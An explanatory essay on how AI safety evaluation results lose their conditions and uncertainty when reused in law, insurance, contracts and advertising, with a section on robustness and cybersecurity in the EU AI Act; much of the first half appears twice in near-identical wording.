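# What gets lost when technical AI safety claims become law, insurance terms, purchase contracts and advertising

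## What does a technical safety claim say, and what do lawyers, insurers, buyers and advertisers need from it?

Researchers test AI models for safety and publish what they find. Some findings concern robustness, which is how well a model performs when its inputs change, by accident or through an attack. Others concern interpretability (methods for finding out how a model produces its outputs), dangerous capabilities, or error rates. Each finding comes with conditions, such as the version of the model, the set of test questions, the kind of attacker, and the margin of error. Legislators, insurers, buyers and advertisers then reuse the same words for their own purposes and rarely have room for all the conditions.

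A technical safety claim is a statement that a named system showed a named property in a named test, with stated conditions and uncertainty. A condition is anything that must hold for the claim to be true. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do under stated conditions. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers.

### The parts of a claim

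In an invented example, a research team tests Larkspur 3.2, a chat model, together with Gatepost 1.4, a filter that screens incoming messages and outgoing replies. The team sends 1,000 harmful requests, and the combined system refuses 984. The full safety claim has six parts.

| Part | In the invented example |
|---|---|
| Object tested | Larkspur 3.2 with the Gatepost 1.4 filter, on default settings |
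| Property | Refusing harmful requests |
| Test | 1,000 requests, drawn at random from a large pool that the team wrote; two trained readers judge each reply |
| Conditions | March 2026; typed English; one message at a time; no attempt to disguise the purpose |
| Result and uncertainty | 984 refusals, or 98.4%; 95% confidence interval about 97.4% to 99.0% |
| Inference | The combination refuses nearly all plainly worded requests of this kind. The team did not try disguised requests and could not rule out that many would get through |

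Other authors divide the claim differently. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon, then examine the claims its makers base on it. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, records a claim's object, population of cases, conditions, outcome and period. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, put a precise definition between the broad concept and the measuring instrument, and complain that machine learning researchers tend to skip this definition.

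That missing definition matters for Larkspur because nobody can measure safety directly. The test measures refusal instead, which makes it a proxy evaluation, a test of one property used as a stand-in for another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) notes that most studies of jailbreaking (getting a system to comply with requests it should refuse) treat safety and refusal as the same thing, and that other researchers increasingly question this. A definition can also be precise without capturing what makes a response undesirable, as in the paper's example of counting any response that contains the word "hibiscus".

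The object in the example is a system, not a model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no clear or consistent distinction between the two terms. It proposes defining a model as a set of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) plus the architecture that computes with them. A system is one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects these to any other components. The paper's text counts filters as part of the system, though its tables are less definite about filters that have trained parameters of their own. The object can also include human procedures. Reynolds describes a legal research tool whose tested object would include the lawyer's review of each memo.

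The confidence interval allows for luck in the draw. Suppose the team repeated the exercise many times with fresh requests from the pool and computed an interval each time by the same method. About 95% of those intervals would contain the true refusal rate. The interval here comes from the Wilson formula, which *CogniLoad* (2025), a reasoning benchmark, also uses for its error bars:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)+z^2/(4n)}{n}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

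With an observed rate p̂ of 0.984, n of 1,000 requests and z of 1.96 (the value for 95%), the Wilson interval is 97.4% to 99.0%. If Larkspur had refused all 1,000 requests, the interval would still extend down to 99.6%. The more familiar textbook interval shrinks towards zero width as a score nears 100%, which wrongly suggests certainty, so *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small test sets. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) likewise found that the Wilson interval and the Jeffreys interval, which is Bayesian, performed best in simulations on pass-or-fail data.

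A percentage like 98.4% can describe performance on a fixed set of test questions or estimate performance across the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, distinguishes the two. The Larkspur interval is for the wider population. An interval for only those 1,000 requests would usually be narrower, because it would leave out the uncertainty from which requests happened to be selected.

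Neither interval accounts for measurement errors. If the two readers mistook ten half-answers for refusals, the correct count is 974, or 97.4%, and the printed range doesn't show the mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues worry more about such systematic errors than about sampling variation. They also distinguish three kinds of statement that are often confused. "984 of 1,000" is descriptive. "Between 97.4% and 99.0% of similar requests" is inferential, because it includes requests the team didn't send. "Larkspur is safe" is evaluative, and it depends on whether refusal was the right thing to count.

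Even the inferential statement applies only to requests similar to those in the pool. Distribution shift is the difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a model and the data it receives in use. French speakers, teenagers writing slang, or a patient attacker who spreads one request over twenty messages would cause it. Reynolds's test for whether two sets of cases match is to compare the rules for including cases in each set. A shared label such as "legal tasks" or "harmful requests" does not show that they match.

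Published claims often lack some of these parts before any lawyer sees them. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) drew recommendations from 52 studies of evaluation practice and found that those studies attribute the weakness more to poor disclosure than to how researchers run the tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what a report on a chemical or biological evaluation should state, including the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of items and the uncertainty.

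### Six ways to lose the meaning

The simplest change to a claim is dropping a condition. "Larkspur refuses 98.4% of harmful requests" leaves out what language the test requests were in, that they were plainly worded, and the month of the test, so readers will naturally apply the figure to whatever requests they have in mind.

The object of the claim can also change from model to system or back. Sun and colleagues note that companies often sell a bundle of model, filters and standing instructions under the name "model", so the switch can happen without any change in wording. Combining evidence about the parts doesn't solve this, because, as Reynolds points out, good evidence for each of two links is not yet good evidence for the chain. Suppose the team had tested the parts separately and found that Larkspur alone refuses 92% of the requests and Gatepost alone stops 80%. Multiplying the two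 failure rates, 8% and 20%, gives 1.6%, exactly the failure rate of the pair. But multiplying is valid only if the filter does as well on the requests that get past the model as on all the others. The pair could refuse anywhere from 92% of the requests, if the filter misses every one that gets past the model, to 100%, if it catches them all.

A measured quantity can become a yes or no. Once someone sets a threshold of 98%, the score of 98.4% becomes "compliant", and that label omits the uncertainty interval, which extends below the threshold.

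An evaluation can show that a capability or weakness is present, give good grounds to think it is absent, or do neither. In their checklist, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state what results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern. They also warn that a low score can result from a tester's failure to draw out what the model can do. Most documents outside research allow for only two outcomes, so an undecided result such as "we could not rule it out" can become "it can" or "it cannot".

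Other terms widen or narrow in meaning. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) look at words with a narrow technical sense and a broad everyday one. "Alignment" suggests moral harmony between machines and people, but researchers often measure it through narrow stand-ins, such as how well a model has learned from human preferences. A speaker can benefit from the broad sense and, when someone objects, fall back on the narrow one. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting", and they don't think it requires an intention to deceive. A term can also narrow, as when a rule about "safety" ends up covering only refusals.

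Finally, someone else can gain the authority to define a term. In the example, the research team decided what counted as a harmful request. A regulator, a claims adjuster or a customer may later define it differently, and the 98.4% would not apply under their definition.

### A duty in a statute

Legislators need a rule that gives an official a yes or no answer when applied to a responsible party. Sun and colleagues, drawing on the legal drafting literature, hold that a non-specialist must be able to decide from the text of a legal definition alone what it covers. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) describes the basic choice between a rule, whose content lawmakers set before people act, and a standard, which gets its content afterwards from whoever judges the conduct. Rules typically cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply.

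As a rule, the invented result might read:

> A developer shall ensure that its AI model refuses at least 98 percent of harmful requests.

An official could enforce this duty, but it leaves out most of the original claim, including the conditions. It applies to the model rather than the system, so it covers Larkspur without Gatepost, which the team never tested, and it falls on the developer even where another company runs the filter. The refusal rate has been reduced to a pass or fail, with a real chance of error near the threshold. A system whose true refusal rate is 97.9%, just below the required rate, would still score 984 or better on a fresh sample of 1,000 about one time in six.

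The legislature could write a standard instead:

> A developer shall take reasonable care that its AI model refuses harmful requests.

Now there is no number to misread, but a court or regulator will decide what "reasonable" and "harmful" mean, possibly years later. It is debatable whether that counts as damage. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), which discusses the European Union's AI Act, argues that legislators cannot remove all legal uncertainty in advance and, within reason, shouldn't try, because uncertainty leaves room for several groups to work out what an abstract requirement means in practice. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) reach a similar position for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Specific rules give developers certainty, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking, so the chapter recommends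 starting mostly with broad principles under close supervision and adding rules over time. Like them, I think a fixed percentage in primary law would be the worse choice for the Larkspur figure, because the next version of the model would make it out of date before the first case came to court.

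## What does a technical safety claim say, and what do lawyers, insurers, buyers and advertisers need from it?

Researchers test AI models for safety and publish their findings. Some findings concern robustness, which is how well a model maintains its performance when its inputs change by accident or through an attack. Others concern interpretability (methods for finding out how a model produces its outputs), dangerous capabilities or error rates. Each finding comes with conditions, such as the version of the model, the set of test questions, the kind of attacker and the margin of error. Legislators, insurers, buyers and advertisers reuse the researchers' words for their own purposes, and they rarely have room for all the conditions.

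A technical safety claim is a statement that a named system showed a named property in a named test, with stated conditions and a stated uncertainty. A condition is anything that must hold for the claim to be true. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do under stated conditions. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers.

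### The parts of a claim

In an invented example, a research team tests a chat model, Larkspur 3.2, together with Gatepost 1.4, a filter that screens incoming messages and outgoing replies. The team sends 1,000 harmful requests, and the combination refuses 984. The claim has six parts when written in full.

| Part | In the invented example |
|---|---|
| Object tested | Larkspur 3.2 with the Gatepost 1.4 filter, on default settings |
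| Property | Refusing harmful requests |
| Test | 1,000 requests, drawn at random from a large pool that the team wrote; two trained readers judge each reply |
| Conditions | March 2026; typed English; one message at a time; no attempt to disguise the purpose |
| Result and uncertainty | 984 refusals, or 98.4%; 95% confidence interval about 97.4% to 99.0% |
| Inference | The combination refuses nearly all plainly worded requests of this kind. The team did not try disguised requests and could not rule out that many would get through |

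Other authors divide the claim differently. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon, and then look at what its makers claim based on it. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, records the object, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, put a precise definition between the broad concept and the instrument that measures it, and complain that machine learning researchers tend to skip this definition.

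That missing definition matters for Larkspur because nobody can measure "safety" directly. The test measures refusal instead, which makes it a proxy evaluation, meaning a test that substitutes something measurable for the property of interest. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that most studies of jailbreaking (getting a system to comply with requests it should refuse) treat safety and refusal as the same thing, and that other researchers increasingly question this. A definition can also be precise but irrelevant to safety. The paper gives the example of defining an undesirable response as any response that contains the word "hibiscus".

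The object in the example is a system, not a model. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no clear or consistent line between the two terms. They propose defining a model as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) plus the architecture that computes with them. A system would be one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects these to any other components. Their text counts filters as part of the system, though their tables are less definite about filters that have trained parameters of their own. The object can also include human procedures. Reynolds describes a legal research tool whose tested object would include the lawyer's review of each memo.

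The confidence interval allows for luck in the draw. Suppose the team repeated the exercise many times with fresh requests from the pool and computed an interval each time by the same method. About 95% of those intervals would contain the true refusal rate. The interval here comes from the Wilson formula, which *CogniLoad* (2025), a reasoning benchmark, also uses for its error bars:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)+z^2/(4n)}{n}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

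With an observed rate p̂ of 0.984, n of 1,000 requests and z of 1.96 (the value for 95%), the Wilson interval runs from 97.4% to 99.0%. The more familiar textbook interval shrinks towards zero width as a score nears 100%, which wrongly suggests certainty. If Larkspur had refused all 1,000 requests, the Wilson interval would still reach down to 99.6%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small test sets. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the Wilson interval and the Jeffreys interval, which is Bayesian, scored best in simulations on pass-or-fail data.

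A percentage like 98.4% can describe performance on a fixed set of test questions or estimate performance across the wider set of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes between the two. The Larkspur interval is for the wider set. Anyone who cares only about those particular 1,000 requests can ignore the uncertainty that comes from which requests happened to be selected, and would need a different and usually narrower interval.

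Neither interval accounts for measurement errors. If the two readers mistook ten half-answers for refusals, the correct count is 974, or 97.4%, but the printed range doesn't reflect that mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues worry more about this kind of systematic mismeasurement than about sampling variation. They also distinguish three kinds of statement that people often confuse. "984 of 1,000" is descriptive. "Between 97.4% and 99.0% of similar requests" is inferential, because it includes requests the team didn't send. "Larkspur is safe" is evaluative, and it depends on whether refusal was the right thing to count.

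Even the inferential statement covers only requests similar to those in the pool. Distribution shift is the difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a model and the data it receives in use. French speakers, teenagers writing slang, or a patient attacker who spreads one request over twenty messages would cause it. Reynolds decides whether two sets of cases match by comparing the rules for including cases in each. A shared label such as "legal tasks" or "harmful requests" doesn't show that they match.

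Published claims often lack some of these parts before any lawyer sees them. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) drew recommendations from 52 studies of evaluation practice and found that those studies attribute the weakness more to what researchers disclose than to how they run the tests. For chemical and biological evaluations, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist of what a report should state, including the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of test items and the uncertainty.

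### Six ways to lose the meaning

The simplest change is to drop a condition. "Larkspur refuses 98.4% of harmful requests" leaves out the language and month of the test and the fact that the requests were plainly worded, so readers will apply the figure to whatever requests they have in mind.

The object of a claim can also change, from model to system or back again. Sun and colleagues note that companies often sell a bundle of model, filters and standing instructions under the name "model", so the object can change while the wording stays the same. Evidence about the separate parts doesn't establish how the system performs. Suppose the team had tested the parts separately and found that Larkspur alone refuses 92% of the requests and Gatepost alone stops 80%. Multiplying the two failure rates, 8% and 20%, gives 1.6%, exactly the failure rate of the pair. But the multiplication is valid only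 if the filter does as well on the requests that get past the model as on all the others. The pair could refuse anywhere from 92% of the requests, if the filter misses all those that get past the model, to 100%, if it catches them all. Reynolds states the general principle that good evidence for each of two links is not yet good evidence for the chain.

A measured quantity can become a yes or no. Once someone sets a threshold of 98%, the score of 98.4% becomes "compliant", and readers no longer see that the interval around it extends below the threshold.

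An evaluation may show that a capability or weakness is present, give good grounds to think it is absent, or do neither. The checklist from McCaslin and colleagues covers what results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern. They also warn that a low score can reflect a tester's failure to draw out what the model can do. Most documents outside research allow only two outcomes, so an undecided result has to be recorded as one of them, and "we could not rule it out" can become "the model can do it" or "the model cannot do it".

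Other terms widen or narrow in meaning. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) examines words with a narrow technical sense and a broad everyday one. "Alignment", for example, suggests moral harmony between machines and people, but researchers typically measure it through narrow stand-ins, such as how well a model has learned from human preferences. A speaker can benefit from the broad sense and fall back on the narrow one when someone objects. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting" and don't think it requires an intention to deceive. A term's meaning can also narrow, as when a rule about "safety" ends up covering only refusals.

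Finally, someone else can end up defining a term. In the example, the research team decided what counted as a harmful request. A regulator, a claims adjuster or a customer may later define it differently, and the 98.4% was not measured using their definition.

### A duty in a statute

Legislators need a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer when an official applies it to a responsible party. Sun and colleagues, drawing on the legal drafting literature, hold that a legal definition must let a non-specialist decide from the text alone what it covers. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers set before people act, from standards, whose content is set afterwards by whoever judges the conduct. Rules typically cost more to write than standards but less to interpret and apply.

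As a rule, the invented result might read:

> A developer shall ensure that its AI model refuses at least 98 percent of harmful requests.

An official could enforce this, but it omits most of the claim, including the conditions. It covers the model instead of the system, so the duty applies to Larkspur without Gatepost, which the team never tested, and falls on the developer even where another company runs the filter. It also replaces the quantity with a yes or no, which has a real chance of being wrong near the threshold. For example, a system with a true refusal rate of 97.9%, just below the required rate, would still score 984 or better on a fresh draw of 1,000 about one time in six.

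The legislature could write a standard instead:

> A developer shall take reasonable care that its AI model refuses harmful requests.

Now there is no number to misread, but a court or regulator will decide what "reasonable" and "harmful" mean, possibly years later. Whether that counts as damage is debatable. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), which discusses the European Union's AI Act, argues that legislators cannot remove all legal uncertainty in advance and, within reason, shouldn't want to, because the uncertainty lets several groups work out what an abstract requirement means in practice. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar position on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Specific rules give developers certainty, but they can date quickly and encourage box-ticking, so the chapter recommends starting mostly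 from broad principles under close supervision and adding rules over time. The Larkspur figure supports this approach because it describes one version in one month, and a percentage written into primary law would probably remain there after the product was gone.

### A trigger in an insurance policy

Insurers need a price and a trigger, which is the event that must happen before the insurer owes a payment. IRMI's reference entry *coverage trigger* describes two kinds for liability policies, which cover harm to other people. An "occurrence" policy requires the injury or damage to happen during the policy period, while a "claims-made" policy is triggered when somebody makes a claim.

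An occurrence version of the invented result could run:

> The Insurer will pay for injury or damage that occurs during the policy period and results from the Insured's AI system answering a harmful request. The Insurer will not pay if the request exploited the system's known vulnerability to disguised requests.

The policy refers to a single event instead of a rate. "AI system" now means whatever the insured company is running, including next month's update. A claims adjuster will decide whether the request was harmful, already knowing what the answer led to. The exclusion mistakenly treats disguised requests as a known weakness, when the team had written only that it could not rule out problems with them and nobody had tested for any.

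The price is harder still to set. In its simplest form, the expected yearly cost is the product of four numbers: harmful requests per year, the share that the system answers, the share of those answers that lead to a claim, and the average cost of a claim. The evaluation provides only the second number. If users send 200,000 harmful requests a year, all of the kind that the team tested, the system will answer about 3,200 of them, or anywhere from 2,000 to 5,200 given the interval. No one knows how many of those answers will end in injury. The failures may also be correlated. Reynolds points out that developers can copy one AI component into many products at high volume, so a single unsupported assumption can cause the same failure repeatedly. If all sixteen misses in the test share a cause, anyone who discovers it can exploit it thousands of times.

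### A term in a purchase contract

Buyers need an acceptance test, which the product must pass before they are bound to keep it, and a remedy if it fails. They do read evaluation reports: NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, lists procurement specialists among the users of such reports. A careless supplier might sign this:

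> The Supplier warrants that Larkspur 3.2 with Gatepost 1.4 will refuse at least 98.4% of harmful requests in the Buyer's acceptance test of 1,000 requests. If it does not, the Buyer may reject the System and recover all fees.

Unlike the statute and the insurance policy, the contract keeps the object of the original claim, but it drops the uncertainty. The supplier has promised its best estimate as a minimum. A system whose true refusal rate is exactly 98.4% would fail a fresh test of this size about 43% of the time by chance. If the minimum were 97.4%, the lower end of the interval, the same system would fail less than 1% of the time, but the buyer would have to accept some systems that are worse than the one it thought it was buying.

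The contract also lets the buyer define "harmful", because the buyer writes the test. A hospital might reasonably fill it with questions about drug doses, and a bank with questions about fraud. The original 98.4% was measured on a different mix of requests, so neither buyer can rely on it to predict the result of its own test. The parties can avoid this mismatch by attaching the team's request pool and scoring instructions to the contract, but the resulting test may have little relevance to the hospital or the bank.

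### A line in an advertisement

Advertisers need a short comparison that a customer can take in at a glance:

> Larkspur: 98% safe. Can't be tricked. Safer than the leading rival.

The advertisement leaves out every condition, the filter and the interval. It also replaces "refused" with "safe", which most customers will take to include protection against wrong medical advice, leaked data and many other problems the team never examined. If a customer complains, the company can say that "safe" only meant "refused" and cite the 984 refusals. The claim "can't be tricked" distorts the sentence about disguised requests in the opposite direction from the underwriter's misreading.

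The test provides no basis for the comparison with a rival. Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical analogy to explain when such a comparison is valid. Nobody would accept that a new treatment is superior because its two-year survival rate beats the old treatment's three-year rate. Similarly, two refusal rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable things, with compatible kinds of request, attackers and definitions of success, and only if each test measures its target well. An advertisement could accurately report 98% against a rival's 97%, but the rival might well be the safer product if its test was full of disguised attempts.

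## What did "robustness" come to mean in the EU AI Act?

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires "high-risk" AI systems to be robust but, unlike the invented statute for Larkspur, gives no number. High-risk systems are those that could seriously affect people's safety or rights, such as software that sorts job applicants or helps to diagnose disease. Researchers use "robustness" for both accidents and attacks, but the Act uses it only for accidents and puts attacks under "cybersecurity". It applies both duties to whole systems instead of models and leaves the required level to technical standards. By late October 2026 nobody had published the standard on robustness, and the duties will not apply before December 2027.

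### How researchers measure robustness

Researchers usually measure a model's robustness by changing its inputs and seeing how far its accuracy falls from its level on ordinary test data. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) compare this practice with the Act's wording. They distinguish accidental changes, such as distribution shift or noise in an image, from deliberate ones. The best-known deliberate changes produce adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model makes a mistake.

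Suppose a company sells a classifier that reports whether a chest X-ray shows signs of tuberculosis. It answers correctly on 95% of images from the kinds of scanner in its training data and 88% of images from a new scanner. When testers run an attack that slightly alters the pixels of images from the familiar scanners, its accuracy falls to 30%.

In symbols, let f(x) be the classifier's answer for image x, and y the correct answer. Accuracy on a population of images D is the probability that the two agree:

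$$A(D)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[f(x)=y\right]$$

If D′ is the population of images from the new scanner, the accidental drop is A(D) − A(D′). For attacks, an image counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every alteration δ up to some size ε:

$$A_{\varepsilon}(D)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every }\ \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon\right]$$

Testers usually can't try every alteration, so they run the attacks they know. Sampling error aside, 30% is therefore an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it. That figure is already worse than tossing a coin because the attacker chooses alterations that cause wrong answers. The 88% applies to only one scanner, and the result on another may be better or worse.

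Neither drop means much until someone specifies the test. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) divides that specification into "robustness of what" (the aspect of performance that should stay stable) and "robustness to what" (the changes it should withstand). The paper compares two published studies of medical image classifiers that use the same general type of neural network. In one, researchers tested a kidney cancer classifier against six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. In the other, they trained a tuberculosis classifier on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. A good result in either study could support the claim that "the classifier is robust", but a hospital could infer very little about attacks from the tuberculosis study, or about new patient populations from the kidney study.

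### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The robustness requirement is in Article 15, "Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity". Paragraph 1 requires systems to have an "appropriate level" of all three and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Paragraph 2 directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to declare the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them.

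Paragraph 4 requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. It names adversarial examples and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data.

Nolte and colleagues therefore match paragraph 4 with the accidental half of the research concept and paragraph 5 with the deliberate half. The match is rough. Paragraph 5 also covers confidentiality attacks, which may extract private data without changing any answers. And a new scanner is not obviously an error, a fault or an inconsistency, because the scanner and the classifier both work as built but work poorly together. Recital 75, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also mentions "unexpected situations",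 which would cover the scanner better, but recitals guide interpretation and don't create duties of their own.

The paragraphs also require different levels of effort. Under "appropriate" in paragraph 1, a provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) can weigh costs and purposes. "As resilient as possible" in paragraph 4 suggests that it should keep improving resilience until it has exhausted the available techniques. Suppose retraining would raise the classifier's score on the new scanner from 88% to 93% but lower its ordinary accuracy from 95% to 94%. Paragraph 4 taken alone seems to require the retraining. Under paragraph 1, the provider could reply that 88% was already appropriate and that ordinary accuracy matters too. Nolte and colleagues point out this discrepancy, which the Article does not resolve.

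Paragraph 5, which covers attacks, does not include the words "as possible". Read literally, it requires the system to be resilient without qualification, although the technical solutions need only be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The stricter-sounding duty therefore applies to the kind of robustness on which the invented classifier scored 30%.

Nolte and colleagues also note that the Act doesn't define "consistently" or "lifecycle". If a classifier scores 95% in January and 88% in June, after the hospital changes scanners, it might count as inconsistent, or it might count as consistent because it still scores 95% on the images it was intended for. The lifecycle could end when the provider stops supporting the product or when the last hospital switches it off. If the new scanner arrives between those two dates, the provider's duty depends on which date ends the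 lifecycle.

Finally, the Act regulates AI systems, while most robustness research tests models. This difference can help a provider. Suppose the X-ray product includes a check that recognises images from unfamiliar scanners and sends 90% of them to a radiologist. Of 1,000 images from the new scanner, the model would see only 100. If the check catches difficult and easy images at the same rate, the model would get about 12 wrong instead of 120. The model's accuracy on those images is still 88%, but the system is much safer. Recital 75 encourages this sort of design, including mechanisms that interrupt operation when something is wrong. A published robustness score for the model therefore doesn't establish whether the system complies.

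### Where the split came from

Nolte and colleagues show that earlier EU documents covered both attacks and accidents under robustness. In 2019, ethics guidelines from an expert group advising the Commission required "technical robustness and safety", which included resilience to attack. The Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI likewise put resilience to attacks and manipulation under "robustness and accuracy". The 2021 draft of the Act then named cybersecurity separately and gave it its own paragraph, and the final Act kept that structure. One plausible reason is that the EU already had cybersecurity laws and a cybersecurity agency that could cover attacks on AI.

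The split does little harm within Article 15, because the same provider owes both duties for the same system. Some cases fit neither paragraph neatly, such as an employee who alters X-rays to support false insurance claims. The employee may be neither "unauthorised" nor a "third party", and the alteration isn't an ordinary error, but a court could probably stretch one of the paragraphs to cover it. The split matters more where a rule contains only one of the two words.

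Article 55 is such a rule. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are very capable models that the Act identifies partly by the amount of computation used in training. Providers must ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but the Article has no matching duty of robustness. The related recitals explain cybersecurity mainly in terms of leaks, theft, unauthorised release and attempts to get around safety measures, a rather different list from the one in Article 15.

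Article 55, which regulates models, requires "adversarial testing" to find and reduce systemic risks. A developer could satisfy that by having testers try to obtain instructions for a weapon, without measuring how accuracy changes on unfamiliar inputs. Article 15 regulates systems, so a company that builds an X-ray product on one of these models is responsible for the product's robustness, even if it can't retrain the model.

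### What a buyer learns from "95%"

The classifier's three results belong under three different legal terms:

| Result | Legal term | Duty in Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% on ordinary images | Accuracy | Declare it, with the metric, in the instructions (paragraph 3) |
| 88% on the new scanner's images | Robustness | Be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies (paragraph 4) |
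| 30% under attack | Cybersecurity | Be resilient against unauthorised third parties (paragraph 5) |

All three also bear on the "appropriate level" in paragraph 1, and the fall from 95% to 88% bears on "consistently".

Suppose a hospital sees only the 95% figure. It reads 10,000 chest X-rays a year, 3,000 of them taken on the new scanner. It would expect 500 mistakes, but the classifier would make about 710, including 360 on images from the new scanner. The hospital would have no warning of this and could not tell the product from a rival that gets 95% on ordinary images and 94% on images from the new scanner. It would also not know how the classifier performs under attack.

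The hospital would not learn much even about ordinary use from an accuracy figure alone. If 5% of the test images show tuberculosis, a classifier that answers "healthy" every time is 95% accurate and misses every patient. So it matters that paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the metric as well as the level. Tamponi and colleagues stress that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes are worst. For a tuberculosis screen, the hospital would want to know recall (the share of actual cases that the classifier finds) and how far it drops on the new scanner.

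Article 13 of the Act, on transparency, partly fills this gap. It requires the instructions to cover the levels of robustness and cybersecurity at which the provider tested the system, and any known circumstances that could affect them. A provider who knew about the 88% and printed only the 95% would therefore probably breach Article 13, even if it satisfied Article 15(3). But Article 13 doesn't list the tests that a provider must run. A provider could test the classifier on slightly blurred images, report a one-point drop under the heading "robustness", and never try another scanner. The provider could also define the product's intended purpose as reading images from a short list of scanners. That would be an improvement if the hospital read the list, because the claim would again state which scanners it applies to.

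### The case for leaving the words open

There is a good case for vague wording, and the two medical studies support it. No single minimum accuracy could have suited both a kidney cancer classifier facing attacks and a tuberculosis classifier facing a new population, let alone software that ranks job applicants. Attack methods also improve. If legislators had required 80% accuracy under a particular attack in 2024, providers could have trained their models against that attack and ignored later ones. An open term such as "appropriate" lets standards bodies, regulators and courts raise or adapt the duty without a new law. Schuett and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue for starting with broad principles and adding detailed rules later.

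The Act leaves the detail mainly to harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. According to the JRC, the Commission's research service, the Act lays down essential requirements and standards define how to meet them in practice. Using a standard is voluntary but brings a large legal advantage. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a harmonised standard, authorities presume that a product following it complies with the law, and they bear the burden of proving otherwise, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

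So the defence depends on somebody writing the standards. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, for them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, version of 21 October 2026). By the date of that version, they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) had announced a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of having the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

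The robustness standard looks unlikely to meet that target. Work began in May 2025 on a combined standard for accuracy and robustness, Part 2 of a series on trustworthiness, according to the German standards body's project page (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*). By July 2026, a Luxembourg data sheet listed Part 2 as a standard on transparency (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026). Accuracy is now Part 4 and robustness is Part 5. DIN's page for Part 5, which has the same title, gives a start date of 4 August 2026. The drafters may well be reusing text from the combined version, so the date probably makes the work look newer than it is. Still, robustness appears to be behind the part on logging, which had already gone out to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026, cover page). After publication, the Commission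 must also review each standard before the Official Journal can list it.

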